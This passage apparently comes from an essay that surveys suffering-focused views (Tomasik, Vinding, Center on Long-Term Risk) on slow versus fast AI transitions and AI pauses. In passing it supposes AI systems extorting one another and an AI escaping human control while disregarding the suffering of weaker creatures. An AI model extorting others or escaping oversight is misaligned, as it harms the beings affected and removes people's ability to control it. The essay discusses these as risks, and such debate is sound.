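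Center on Long-Term Risk's *Altruists Should Prioritize Artificial Intelligence* also argues that advanced AI could deserve serious attention even if it were a century away, because nobody knows how long it will take to give AI ethical goals or to make an arms race less dangerous. This is a reason to start early, but it supports a slower transition only if people use the extra time for that work.

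A slow transition could increase suffering from extortion, because it is more likely to leave several AI systems of similar strength, and extortion requires at least two parties. A system that dominated everyone from the beginning would have little need to threaten anybody, though it might still cause great suffering for other reasons. Tomasik's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering* warns that an AI that escaped human control might not care about preventing the suffering of weaker creatures. Tomasik expects a gradual transition, in which many parts of society adapt together, but doesn't rule out a single project suddenly pulling ahead.

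Vinding, who also gives special weight to reducing suffering, writes in *Thoughts on AI pause* that it is highly uncertain, on almost any impartial set of values, whether any realistic pause would be good overall. He thinks most people who call for one are too confident. Elsewhere he notes that one set of values could gain lasting control in a slow transition as well as a fast one. He suggests that if growth is slow, people trying to influence the outcome may be more likely to succeed and less likely to cause accidental harm. That would be a reason to prepare more for slow transitions, whether or not anyone can bring one about.
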